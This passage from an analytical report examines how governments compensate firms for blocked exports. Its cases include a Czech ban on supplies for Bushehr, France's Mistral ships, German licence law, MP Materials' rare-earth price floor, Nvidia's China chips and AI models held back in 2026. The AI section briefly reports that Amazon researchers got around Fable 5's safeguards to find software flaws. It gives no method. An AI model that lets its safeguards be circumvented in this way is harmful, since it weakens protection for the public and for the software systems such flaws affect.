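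ZVVZ had to bargain with the government. The dollar amounts below use a rate of about 35 crowns to the dollar, the rate used in Bonorianto and Dissenova (2000), *News Review for the Czech Republic*.

| Figure | Crowns (millions) | Dollars (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the contract | about 1,000 | 29 |
| Grégr's promise in February (75 per cent) | about 750 | 21 |
| Loss claimed by ZVVZ in March | 1,200 | 34 |
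| Government's offer in March | 230 | 7 |

Some press reports gave very different values for the contract, including 200 million crowns and $300 million. About a billion crowns is the most likely value, since it agrees with both Kenclova's figure of $30 million and the size of the company's claim.

ZVVZ was therefore asking for more than the full price of the equipment. That could be reasonable if it had already built everything and also owed its customer damages, or if it was counting later orders it expected to lose. If it had built nothing, it lost only its profit. At a margin of 20 per cent, that would be 200 million crowns, slightly less than the government offered. The two sides argued publicly over the totals, but neither seems to have explained how it calculated its figure.

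The government's offer was less than a third of what Grégr's promise had implied three weeks earlier, probably because the company had lost its bargaining power. In February the directors were threatening to ship the equipment, and the government had no law to stop them. By mid-March the lower house had voted for the ban. Grégr told the company that it could sue but might run into financial difficulties while it waited for a ruling. It is unclear whether ZVVZ received the 230 million crowns or any other compensation.

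The foreign minister, Jan Kavan, said in a television debate that the United States and Israel had promised compensation for the losses. It would have been fair for them to contribute, since they wanted the ban more than the Czechs did. But such a promise is of little use to a company that has no agreement with either government, and it is unclear whether they paid.

### Who else paid for the Bushehr ban

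Several deputies had doubted that the ban would achieve anything. Robert Kopecký, a member of the governing party, said that somebody else would certainly supply the parts if a Czech company did not (Radio Prague's *News Saturday, FEBRUARY 26th, 2000* (2000)). He may have been right, since a leaked American cable, Embassy Prague's *CZECH GOVERNMENT UNDER PRESSURE TO IMPROVE TRADE TIES WITH IRAN* (2005), states that the German company Siemens later supplied the equipment. The cable gives no date or source for this, and it would be surprising if Germany had allowed a sale that its allies had just persuaded the Czechs to abandon. But American diplomats had no obvious reason to invent a failure of their own government's policy.

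Ventilation equipment is easy to replace because many companies can make it. For the ban to deny Iran much, the Czechs would have needed Germany and other possible suppliers to promise not to sell it either.

The ban also hurt Czech companies that had nothing to do with Bushehr. Kavan had insisted that trade with Iran would not suffer, but the embassy reported that Iran was limiting Czech imports in retaliation for both the law and Persian-language broadcasts from Prague. One company hoping to sell 100 trams was told it would not get the deal unless the Czech government did "something positive". Even the Senate's amendment would not have compensated that company, because it covered only contracts to supply the plant.

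Czech officials considered repealing the law in 2005 as a gesture to Iran, but the foreign minister ruled it out. The Communists later made their third attempt to repeal it, arguing that it was obsolete because the plant was complete (Richter, *Communists push for lifting of Iran nuclear plant embargo*). The government eventually proposed repeal, citing the 2015 agreement that lifted international sanctions on Iran (Fox Business, *Czechs refuse to lift ban on nuclear supplies for Iran*). The lower house refused (The Washington Post, *Czechs refuse to lift ban on nuclear supplies for Iran*, 2017). The ban, which parliament had passed in weeks to stop one delivery, was therefore still in force 17 years later. Any payment based on a single contract would not have covered other sales ZVVZ might have made to Bushehr in those years.

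### Two warships for Russia

France's cancelled sale was about 40 times larger. In 2011 the French naval shipbuilder DCNS agreed to build Russia two Mistral-class ships, which carry helicopters, landing craft and several hundred troops. The reported price ranges from €1.12 billion to €1.2 billion.

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, when the first ship was nearly ready. The European Union banned arms sales to Russia that summer but exempted contracts signed before August, so the embargo did not oblige France to cancel. President François Hollande decided to cancel under pressure from France's allies. He postponed the first delivery in November 2014, and on 5 August 2015 he and President Vladimir Putin announced that they had agreed to end the contract.

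France paid Russia about €950 million. About €893 million of this refunded Russia's advance payments, and the other €57 million covered Russian spending on things such as crew training. In exchange, Russia gave up further claims and let France resell the ships. In September, Egypt agreed to buy both for about €950 million, and it received them in 2016.

France resold the Mistral ships for about as much as it had refunded to Russia, but it still lost the rest of the original price, which Russia would have paid on delivery.

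| Payment | € millions |
|---|---|
| Russia's advance payments | +893 |
| France's payment to Russia | −950 |
| Egypt's purchase | +950 |
| Total received for the two ships | 893 |
| Original price | 1,120 to 1,200 |

The French side as a whole therefore received about €230 million to €310 million less than if Russia had taken the ships. It also had to guard and maintain them for longer than planned, remove Russian equipment and adapt them for Egypt. These figures do not show how much of the shortfall fell on taxpayers, because that depended on the shipbuilder's insurance. The state also owned most of DCNS, so it bore part of any loss the company's insurance did not cover.

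The denial was much more effective than at Bushehr. Few countries could build ships of the Mistral's size and type, and most of those were France's allies. Russia began building two of its own in July 2020, almost five years after the settlement.

### Insurance against your own government

DCNS had insured the Russian contract through Coface, which then managed export guarantees for the French state. Besides a customer's default, many public insurers cover the money a manufacturer spends on goods before it can deliver them. This cover includes the risk that the exporter's own government imposes an embargo or cancels the export licence.

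The details vary between countries, but a typical policy pays a fixed share of the costs the exporter cannot recover:

payment = insured share × (costs incurred − customer's money the exporter keeps − proceeds of resale)

Suppose a shipyard spends €85 million building a ship that it has agreed to sell for €100 million, of which the customer has paid €70 million in advance. When the ship is finished, the government cancels the licence. The yard returns the advance and sells the ship elsewhere for €60 million, which leaves €25 million of its costs uncovered. If the policy insures 95 per cent of those costs, it pays €23.75 million. The yard bears the remaining €1.25 million and also loses the €15 million profit it expected.

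Policies like this usually cover costs but not profit, so DCNS could not expect to do as well financially as if it had delivered the ships. Excluding profit makes claims easier to settle, because nobody has to estimate how much was lost. It also leaves the exporter with a reason to find another buyer and to avoid contracts that its government is likely to stop.

Insurance has a clear advantage over the bargaining that ZVVZ faced. The exporter pays a premium, and the two sides agree on the terms before either knows whether the sale will go wrong, so the government cannot cut its offer once it has the law it needs to stop the sale.

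But under this arrangement, the same state decides whether to cancel the licence and pays the claim. Unlike an insurer covering shipwrecks, a public insurer would have to estimate how often its own ministers will change their minds about a customer. A premium high enough to reflect that risk might embarrass the ministers who approved the sale. If the premium is too low, taxpayers subsidise sales to the countries where a cancellation is most likely. France approved the Mistral contract less than three years after Russia's war with Georgia, over the objections of several allies. A shipyard that had to bear the whole political risk might have asked for a larger advance or declined the order.

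### The German right to compensation

German law gives arms makers a right to compensation if the government revokes their export licence, whether or not they bought insurance. Under the War Weapons Control Act, nobody is entitled to a licence to export weapons of war, and officials can revoke one at any time. If they do, section 9 requires the federal government to pay the holder reasonable compensation in money, unless the holder's own misconduct caused the revocation. The amount depends on what the holder can prove it spent for the licensed purpose, and the holder can dispute it in the ordinary civil courts.

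James Constant, the American inventor who could not prove that he had lost a sale because of his secrecy order, would have found this standard much easier to meet. A German arms maker can prove its claim with invoices and payroll records, without finding a witness who would have bought the goods. But it recovers less, because compensation for proven spending does not include profit.

The act applies only to items on an official list of war weapons. Other military equipment and dual-use goods come under foreign trade law, and if officials revoke a licence for them, Germany's general rules on administrative decisions apply. The holder can claim compensation for losses it suffered by relying on the licence if officials revoke it because circumstances have changed or to prevent serious harm to the public. It generally cannot claim if officials reserved the right to revoke in the licence, so an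 agency can generally avoid paying by including that reservation in every licence it grants.

### How Germany stopped the Saudi deliveries

The shipbuilder Lürssen was building patrol boats for Saudi Arabia at its yard in Wolgast, Germany, when Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in October 2018. Press reports put the order at more than 30 boats, of which Lürssen had delivered roughly half. Chancellor Angela Merkel said that month that Germany could not export arms to Saudi Arabia in the circumstances. In November the government also halted deliveries it had already licensed.

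It did so without revoking the licences. Officials asked the holders not to deliver, and later suspended the licences for a few months at a time, renewing each suspension before it expired. A suspended licence still exists, so a company had no straightforward claim under section 9, even though the boats stayed in the yard as they would have after a revocation. Rheinmetall, another large arms maker, threatened to sue over the halt in early 2019, according to German press reports.

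Suspending the licences rather than revoking them was defensible at first, because the government did not know how long the halt would last, and a company that can deliver in six months has lost much less than one that can never deliver. Immediate revocation might have made taxpayers pay for boats that Saudi Arabia would later have accepted. But each extension of the halt weakened this argument. In December 2020, more than two years after the killing, the government extended the halt again and reportedly decided to revoke most of the suspended licences.

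It is doubtful that section 9 would have helped Lürssen anyway, because lightly armed boats for guarding a coast may not count as weapons of war. If they did not, Lürssen would have had to rely on the weaker general rules. It is unclear what the company received from the government for the lost Saudi business, but it did get help in other forms. Lürssen put workers at Wolgast on short-time work, a scheme in which the federal employment agency replaces part of their lost wages. In 2020 the government let it sell some of the boats to Egypt, which had also bought the ships France built for Russia. According to press reports, the government had been preparing several years earlier to back a large Saudi order for patrol boats with export guarantees, so such guarantees may have covered some of the remaining costs.

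### Why revocation is different from refusal

German law compensates a company for a sale lost because officials revoke its export licence, but not for the same sale lost because they refuse one. The main justification is that companies rely on licences they have been granted. An applicant knows that officials may refuse and can wait before buying steel or hiring workers. Once the state has confirmed that the sale is lawful by granting the licence, the company has good reason to start spending. If the state then revokes the licence for the public's benefit, the public should bear the cost of the work the state encouraged.

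The distinction between licence holders and refused applicants also makes the loss easier to measure. A refused applicant can claim only the profit it hoped to earn, and anyone could apply to make an unlikely sale to a hostile country and then claim compensation for the refusal. A licence holder usually has a real contract and has spent money that an auditor can trace.

The Czech Senate applied much the same principle when it limited compensation to agreements signed before 1 March 2000. It treated the signing of a contract, rather than the grant of a licence, as the point after which a company could fairly rely on the law. American law goes further for some farm exports by protecting the signed contract itself from cancellation, except during a war or national emergency.

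However, companies sometimes invest in expectation of a licence they don't yet have. The owners of the Barnwell nuclear plant built it with official encouragement but no operating licence, and would have received nothing under the German approach either. A company that designs a product for one foreign customer may likewise spend most of its money before it applies for an export licence. German arms makers can reduce this risk by asking officials whether a licence is likely before they sign a contract. But a favourable answer isn't a licence, and a government that fears a large compensation claim has a reason to keep its answer vague.

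Compensating firms for revoked licences also gives officials a reason to grant fewer licences, or shorter ones. If a licence lasts one year and a warship takes four to build, the government can decline to renew the licence instead of revoking it, and a statute that compensates only revocation would give the builder no claim for the unfinished ship. Some export-insurance policies cover this case by treating a refusal to renew as a cancellation.

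## Rare earths, 2025 onward: a price floor for a miner that stopped selling to China

German law compensates arms makers only for money they have already spent. In July 2025 the US Defense Department made a much broader promise to MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in North America. MP stopped selling to China, and the department guaranteed it a minimum price on its main product for ten years. The guarantee partly makes up for the lost sales to China, but most of the deal is a subsidy for making magnets in the United States.

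### Magnets and one Chinese buyer

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium, are usually sold together as NdPr and go into the strongest permanent magnets. Fighter jets and drones need these magnets, and so do electric cars, wind turbines and phones. China does about 70 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 per cent of the processing, according to *Will MP Materials Rare Earth Deal Help US Cut Out China?* in Mining Digital. When China restricted exports in the spring of 2025, some carmakers had to pause production.

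MP's mine, at Mountain Pass in California, was part of the same Chinese supply chain. For years MP could not separate the elements in its ore, so it sold a mixed concentrate to Shenghe Resources, a Chinese company that also owned a large stake in MP. Shenghe passed most of the concentrate on to refiners in China. MP Materials' *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to securities regulators, shows that one customer provided 96 per cent of MP's revenue in 2023 and 78 per cent in 2024. The customer is unnamed but is almost certainly Shenghe.

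MP was already becoming less dependent on Shenghe when the government stepped in. It began refining its own concentrate in 2023. By early 2025, refined NdPr oxide brought in 40 per cent of its revenue, according to *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025). MP sold the oxide mainly to Japan, South Korea and other Asian countries.

### What each side gave

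MP signed the agreements on 9 July 2025. The Defense Department, now the Department of War, paid $400 million for preferred shares that it can convert into 13.3 million ordinary shares at $30.03 each. It also received a warrant to buy another 11.2 million shares at the same price within ten years. Together these shares equalled 15 per cent of MP's existing shares, and Argus' *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025) reported that the deal would make the government the largest shareholder. In August the department gave MP a 12-year loan of $150 million to refine samarium, another rare earth.

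MP promised to do its best to build a second magnet factory, called 10X, and to spend up to $600 million of its own cash on this and other projects. It expects to start commissioning 10X in 2028 and eventually to make about 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year there. The department will buy all of the factory's output for ten years, unless the two sides agree to sell some of it to other customers. It will pay the production cost plus a guaranteed $140 million a year, rising by 2 per cent annually.

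If sales to other customers raise the 10X factory's profit above the guarantee, the department receives the first $30 million of the excess and half of the rest. Suppose the factory earns $200 million before interest, tax and depreciation in a year when the guarantee is $140 million. The department receives $45 million of the extra $60 million, leaving MP with $155 million.

MP also estimated the value of the shares, warrant and loan at the time of the deal:

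| What the government received | Cash it paid ($ millions) | Estimated value ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred shares and warrant | 400.0 | 682.6 |
| MP's promise to repay the loan | 150.0 | 86.0 |
| Total | 550.0 | 768.6 |

The government therefore received $218.6 million more than it paid, and MP treats the difference as the value of the price floor. In effect, MP's shareholders gave up part of their company in exchange for the floor. None of the firms in the earlier cases gave the government shares in return for its support.

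### How the floor works

The floor is $110 a kilogram and runs from 1 October 2025 to the end of 2035. Each quarter the department compares it with a benchmark, an average market price for NdPr:

- If the benchmark is below $110, the department pays MP the whole difference.
- If the benchmark is above $110, MP pays the department 30 per cent of the difference, but only once 10X has reached full production.

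The average price in 2024 was $56, according to CRU, a commodities research firm. The table shows what MP would receive at that price and at two others, assuming it sells at the benchmark.

| Benchmark price per kg | Department pays MP | MP pays the department | MP ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56 | $54 | nothing | $110 |
| $90 | $20 | nothing | $110 |
| $130, before 10X is at full production | nothing | nothing | $130 |
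| $130, afterwards | nothing | $6 | $124 |

Using a benchmark gives MP a reason to bargain hard with its customers. If the benchmark is $70 and MP sells at $75, it still receives $40 from the department and ends up with $115. The department also avoids examining MP's costs, a kind of review that took auditors many months after the grain embargo.

MP can claim the payment on NdPr that it has produced but not sold, though only once per kilogram. Its total receipts can therefore end up above or below the guaranteed price, depending on how the market moves between the claim and the sale. If MP claims $50 a kilogram on stockpiled material when the benchmark is $60 and sells it a year later for $85, it receives $135 a kilogram in total. If the price has dropped to $45 by then, it receives $95.

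The sharing of gains favours MP. If NdPr sells at $80 a kilogram for a year, the department loses $30 on every kilogram, and it would need a year at $210 to earn that back on the same output. The department also gets no share of the gains from high NdPr prices for at least the first few years. Its shares in MP are a better way to recover the money, because they should rise in value if MP does well for any reason. The government's share of AI chip revenue, by contrast, came with no promise to cover the seller's losses.

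### When the Chinese sales stopped

MP announced in April 2025, three months before the deal, that it had stopped selling concentrate to China, as the Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy* notes. China had just raised its tariff on American goods to 125 per cent, so MP had a commercial reason to stop.

In its annual report, however, MP Materials says it ended all sales to China in July "to align with the terms" of the agreements. Both dates can be right if the April halt was incomplete or temporary. According to AlphaStreet's transcript of the call, MP's managers told investors that concentrate sales fell between the second and third quarters, so MP must have sold some after March. It may have shipped this concentrate in early April, or after China and the United States cut their tariffs in May.

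The agreements therefore seem to have turned a pause in sales to China into a commitment. Reuters' *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025) also describes the halt as part of the deal. But MP's own summary of its main promises covers only the construction projects. It is unclear how long MP must stay out of the Chinese market, or whether it would lose the price floor if it resumed sales there.

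The government could probably have stopped the sales with an export control and paid nothing. But a ban would not have given MP a reason to build a magnet factory, and it would have done limited harm to China, which has far larger mines of its own. MP's concentrate sales in 2024 equalled about 13 per cent of the following year's world market for rare earths.

### Compensation or subsidy

MP's revenue from concentrate fell from $144.4 million in 2024 to $42.0 million in 2025. Its managers called the lost sales profitable, but MP does not publish the margin. The loss would have shrunk over time anyway, because MP cannot export concentrate that it refines itself.

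MP has earned more from the price floor than it lost by giving up sales to China, whatever its profit margin on those sales was. It earned $93.3 million from the floor in the first six months. At the 2024 rate, six months of concentrate sales would have brought in about $72 million before costs. MP also still owns the unsold concentrate and can refine it later.

Part of the money resembles compensation. In the last quarter of 2025 the floor brought in $51.0 million, mainly for stockpiled concentrate and sales to outside customers. MP sold 562 tonnes of NdPr that quarter at an average of about $62 a kilogram. If the benchmark was also about $62, the payment covered roughly 1,060 tonnes, so nearly half of the payment was for material MP had not sold. Much of that material was concentrate of the kind that used to go to China.

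The rest is a subsidy, because MP already sold oxide to Japan and South Korea before the deal and did not give up those sales. Future payments will also depend on MP's NdPr output rather than the sales to China it gave up, so the subsidy's share should grow as MP refines more of its concentrate.

### Results through November 2026

MP went without sales to China for almost three months before the price floor began. MP Materials (2025) reported no concentrate revenue for the third quarter of 2025, compared with $43.1 million a year earlier, and its loss widened.

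MP Materials (2026) reported a net profit of $9.4 million for the next quarter, which would have been a loss without the $51.0 million from the department under the price floor. The company still lost $85.9 million over 2025 as a whole. Its revenue rose 10 per cent that year to $224.4 million, because it doubled its sales of refined NdPr and began supplying General Motors with materials for magnets.

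Income from the price floor fell to $42.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, although MP Materials (2026) reported record output and sales of NdPr. The benchmark price must have risen, or MP must have claimed for less stockpiled material. Revenue was $90.6 million that quarter and $108.5 million in the next, when MP lost one cent a share (Jones (2026), in *MP Materials (NYSE:MP) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Meets Estimates*). In November MP announced an unexpected adjusted profit for the third quarter, helped by higher sales volumes (Lazenby (2026), in *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*).

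The terms do not appear to have changed. When investors worried that Washington was losing interest in price guarantees for minerals, MP said its contract was binding and the government's obligations remained the same, according to *MP Materials pops after reiterating binding U.S. price-protection agreement remains intact*.

On 19 August 2026, MP's shares stood at $56.68, according to BamSEC's *MP Materials Corp*. At that price, the government would have gained about $650 million by converting its preferred shares and exercising its warrant. By 16 November, the share price had fallen to $36.09, according to Earnings Feed's *MP Materials Corp*, and the potential gain had shrunk to about $150 million. That was still more than MP had earned from the price floor by the end of March, but the government has promised payments until 2035, and another $6.06 fall in the share price would wipe out the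 gain.

### Favouring one firm

The deal gives MP an advantage over any other American company that wants to mine or refine rare earths. A newcomer that needs $90 a kilogram to break even will fail if the market price is $60, while MP receives $110. The government could offer newcomers the same terms, but as MP's largest shareholder it would lose money if they took MP's customers.

The government had a practical reason to choose MP, since no other American company was mining rare earths. James Litinsky, MP's chief executive, told Mining Digital that the deal met an important national security need and that MP was "maintaining our free market public company approach". That fairly describes how MP is run, but it does not help MP's competitors. The Navy also had only one obvious partner when it encouraged General Electric to set up RCA in 1919, and the government spent years trying to undo the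 resulting monopoly.

### The cost to the public

MP mentions no limit on the total payments in its description of the floor. At the 2024 price, the department would owe about $140 million a year on the 2,599 tonnes of NdPr oxide that MP produced in 2025, plus payments for stockpiled concentrate. The bill would double if MP doubled its output. The bill also depends partly on China, whose subsidies hold down the price of rare earths, according to CRU. At 2025 output, each fall of $10 per kilogram in the benchmark would cost the department another $26 million a year.

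The floor exists because low Chinese prices might otherwise put MP out of business or discourage it from expanding. A guarantee capped at a certain sum could run out during a long price war, when MP would need it most. Limiting the number of tonnes covered each year would be a fairer compromise, since the department could at least calculate its largest possible bill.

The department's obligations also depend on money from Title III of the Defense Production Act, a law for supporting industries that matter to defence, and from other funds, according to Hogan Lovells. Congress has to renew the act periodically, and the law firm thought it was likely to do so.

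### Relying on one supplier

The deal aims to reduce American dependence on foreign magnets, but it relies heavily on one company with one mine. A long power cut or equipment failure at Mountain Pass could interrupt supplies to both of MP's magnet factories.

The department may also have agreed to buy more magnets than the armed forces need. The Center on Global Energy Policy expects MP's two factories to produce more than the projected defence demand by the end of the decade, and doubts whether MP can match Chinese and Japanese prices. But Kannan and colleagues think the expansion could make American magnets competitive worldwide. If it doesn't, the department will have to keep buying 10X's output and paying the guaranteed profit.

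Mountain Pass also cannot easily supply everything the factories need. Its ore contains mostly light rare earths such as neodymium, while magnets that must work at high temperatures usually also need heavy ones such as dysprosium. MP is building a plant to refine heavy rare earths, partly from material it buys elsewhere. The department has promised to help MP find supplies for the 10X factory and to reimburse the cost of stockpiling them until the factory opens, with no annual limit.

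## AI chips and models held back in 2025 and 2026

MP Materials got a guaranteed price after it stopped selling to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost far more Chinese business in the same year, but there is no public record of the US government paying it anything. The government later asked Nvidia for a share of its revenue. There is also no public record of payments to Anthropic or OpenAI for the AI models they held back in 2026.

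### Nvidia's lost H20 sales

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed mainly for China after the United States restricted the company's more powerful chips. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025), officials added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department had also restricted the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

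In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) gave three figures for the damage:

- a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock it could not sell and supplies it had agreed to buy
- $2.5 billion of H20 orders it could not ship before the quarter ended
- about $8 billion of H20 sales it expected to lose in the next quarter

Nvidia's loss lay somewhere between the profit on $10.5 billion of sales and the full $10.5 billion, depending on how many of the chips it had already paid for. The loss was probably closer to the full value of the sales than it is for most blocked exports, because few customers outside China wanted an H20. Adding the charge for the written-off chips to the lost sales gives $15 billion, but this counts the cost of those chips twice, because the sales would have paid for them.

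Taxpayers bore a small part of the loss. Nvidia's accounts imply that the $4.5 billion charge reduced its income tax by about $800 million. This was not compensation, since any company pays less tax when it loses money, whatever the reason.

### Paying for permission to sell

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD resume selling these chips in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Four months later it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to some Chinese customers for a 25 per cent share. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, testified to two House committees that December. According to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), he said that President Trump had first proposed 50 per cent and that he had suggested 15 instead. He also said that Nvidia had never paid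 the government a fee or a share of revenue before the 25 per cent arrangement, which would mean that the 15 per cent deal brought in no money from Nvidia.

The government collected the 25 per cent as a tariff. A Taiwanese company makes the H200, so Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States and pay the tariff before sending them on to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the government chose this route to collect the money. The government probably had few other legal options, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control act forbids fees for licence applications.

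This is the reverse of compensation. Suppose Nvidia has a $100 million order from China for chips it has not yet built, which would cost $40 million to make.

| Arrangement | If the government allows the sale | If the government blocks the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary export control | Nvidia earns $60 million | Nvidia earns nothing |
| Full compensation | Nvidia earns $60 million | The government pays Nvidia $60 million |
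| 25 per cent share of revenue | Nvidia earns $35 million and the government $25 million | Neither earns anything |

Compensation and revenue sharing both give the Treasury a financial reason to allow the sale. With full compensation, the firm loses nothing if officials refuse. With revenue sharing, it still bears the whole loss if they refuse, and it earns less if they agree. Revenue sharing also doesn't reduce the security risk. In April 2025 officials were worried about a Chinese supercomputer, and Nvidia's payment to the government doesn't make an H20 any less useful in one.

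Huang told the committees that giving the government a 50 per cent share would have made it very hard for Nvidia to earn a profit. This looks somewhat exaggerated at the company's average margins. In early 2025, production costs took about 29 per cent of its revenue, excluding the H20 charge, and other operating expenses took 11 per cent. Nvidia would have kept about 10 per cent after paying the government half, although its chips for China may have been less profitable than average.

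The arrangement had largely stopped working by late 2026, partly because of China. The Commerce Department licensed Nvidia to sell nearly 580,000 H200s, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce Chinese companies' dependence on American technology. Nvidia wrote down $400 million of unsold H200s in the summer. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The tariff may therefore have raised up to $600 million that quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips and had no plans to resume. She did not say why, but the United States had issued tighter export rules the day before.

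Beijing's restrictions would complicate any claim for compensation. If Washington had banned the H200 and promised to cover Nvidia's losses, it would have had to estimate how many chips China would have let in. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large imports. Paying Nvidia for all of those sales would have given it a windfall, since Beijing, not Washington, was stopping them.

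### Mythos Preview: Anthropic's own decision

The two leading American AI developers held back models and research four times in 2026, but only once after a legal order.

| What the developer held back | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Its own decision | From April, with a safer version on general sale from 9 June |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control order | 12 June to 1 July, with some limits on Mythos 5 afterwards |
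| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Official request | From 26 June until a wide release in July |
| Cryptography research at both companies | Reported official request | Unclear |

Neither company appears to have published an estimate of the revenue it lost on any of these occasions.

Anthropic first publicly described Mythos Preview on 7 April. About a week later, it said it would not release the model to the general public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that the model found flaws in every operating system and browser in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations that run important infrastructure, such as banks and software companies. This programme, Project Glasswing, grew from 20 organisations to 150.

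No law required Anthropic to restrict the model. The company worked with the government on the risks but made the decision itself, so a payment would have given the public nothing it wasn't already getting. The restriction may also have cost Anthropic less than the sales it lost, because the company could have faced lawsuits and lost other customers if criminals had used the model to attack a bank.

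Some of the income was also delayed rather than lost. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to general customers. When a question looked too dangerous, Fable 5 passed it to an older model or left it unanswered. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to chosen organisations. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was still restricting access to Mythos in July, when it published the model's cryptography findings.

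### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The department uses these letters to impose an export licence requirement on a single company, with immediate effect and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

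The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Amazon, which offered the models through its cloud service, withdrew them "in all regions" at Anthropic's request, LBC reported.

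The two sides disagreed about whether the order was necessary. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

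Some commentators suspected that officials issued the order to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If the order was a punishment, cancelling it would have been a better remedy than compensating Anthropic.

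The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. In late June it allowed a list of named organisations, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. On 1 July Anthropic announced in a statement, published by MLex (2026), that the government had lifted the controls. The company said it would bring Fable 5 back gradually. It could offer Mythos 5 to American organisations but still had to agree wider access with the government.

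Anthropic received no money for the 19 days and had to make concessions to get its models back. It added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also agreed to give officials access to its most advanced models before release, share information about new ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for joint research. Spencer Fane notes that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls and set no criteria for doing so.

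Anthropic's loss would be hard to calculate. Its other models stayed on sale, and many customers presumably went back to them, so it lost only the extra profit that Fable 5 would have brought in. Three days of sales are too few to estimate that profit. Exporters in the 1980 grain embargo could use signed contracts and a daily market price to show their losses, but Anthropic had neither for the customers it hoped to win. Some customers may also have moved to a competitor for good, in which case the loss continued after 1 July.

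### GPT-5.6: a request after an order

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit a release without being ordered to. It announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but gave access only to a small group of early testers. Two White House offices had asked it to release the model gradually, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and advised against even a limited launch until other agencies had agreed to it. Altman reportedly told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

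OpenAI said it was complying as a short-term step and did not want such approvals to become the long-term default. No law required it to comply. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that called for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, and officials had not yet worked out how the review would operate.

OpenAI still had good reason to agree. If Sacks's account is right, it had just watched the government force Anthropic to withdraw two models after Anthropic refused a similar request. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that industry representatives told Politico they were reluctant even to ask the White House what its policy was, in case it imposed export controls on them. General Electric was in much the same position in 1919 when it gave up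 the Marconi order at the Navy's request, but it asked how it would get its money back. There is no sign that OpenAI asked the government a similar question.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, warned in late June that the government's actions amounted to "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" and would soon hurt companies' profits. He did not estimate how much. The moratorium was short. In July OpenAI announced a wide release, and Altman described the talks as "very productive", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

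Even a delay of a few weeks can matter, because a model earns the most while it is better than competing models. OpenAI lost less than it might have because its closest competitor's best models were also off the market for the first few days. If the government had delayed only one company, more customers could have switched to a competitor.

### The cryptography request

The most recent request was to pause research rather than hold back a product. By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on 6 December that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. It was unclear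 whether all the companies had agreed.

The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 8 December 2026). The accounts may be at least partly compatible, because another part of the administration could have made the request, or the NSA might not regard a pause in one narrow field as slowing AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when", according to Anthropic (2026). They also restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found*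 (2026). They did not announce a pause, and they defended testing a model's code-breaking abilities before its release as a way to give defenders more time.

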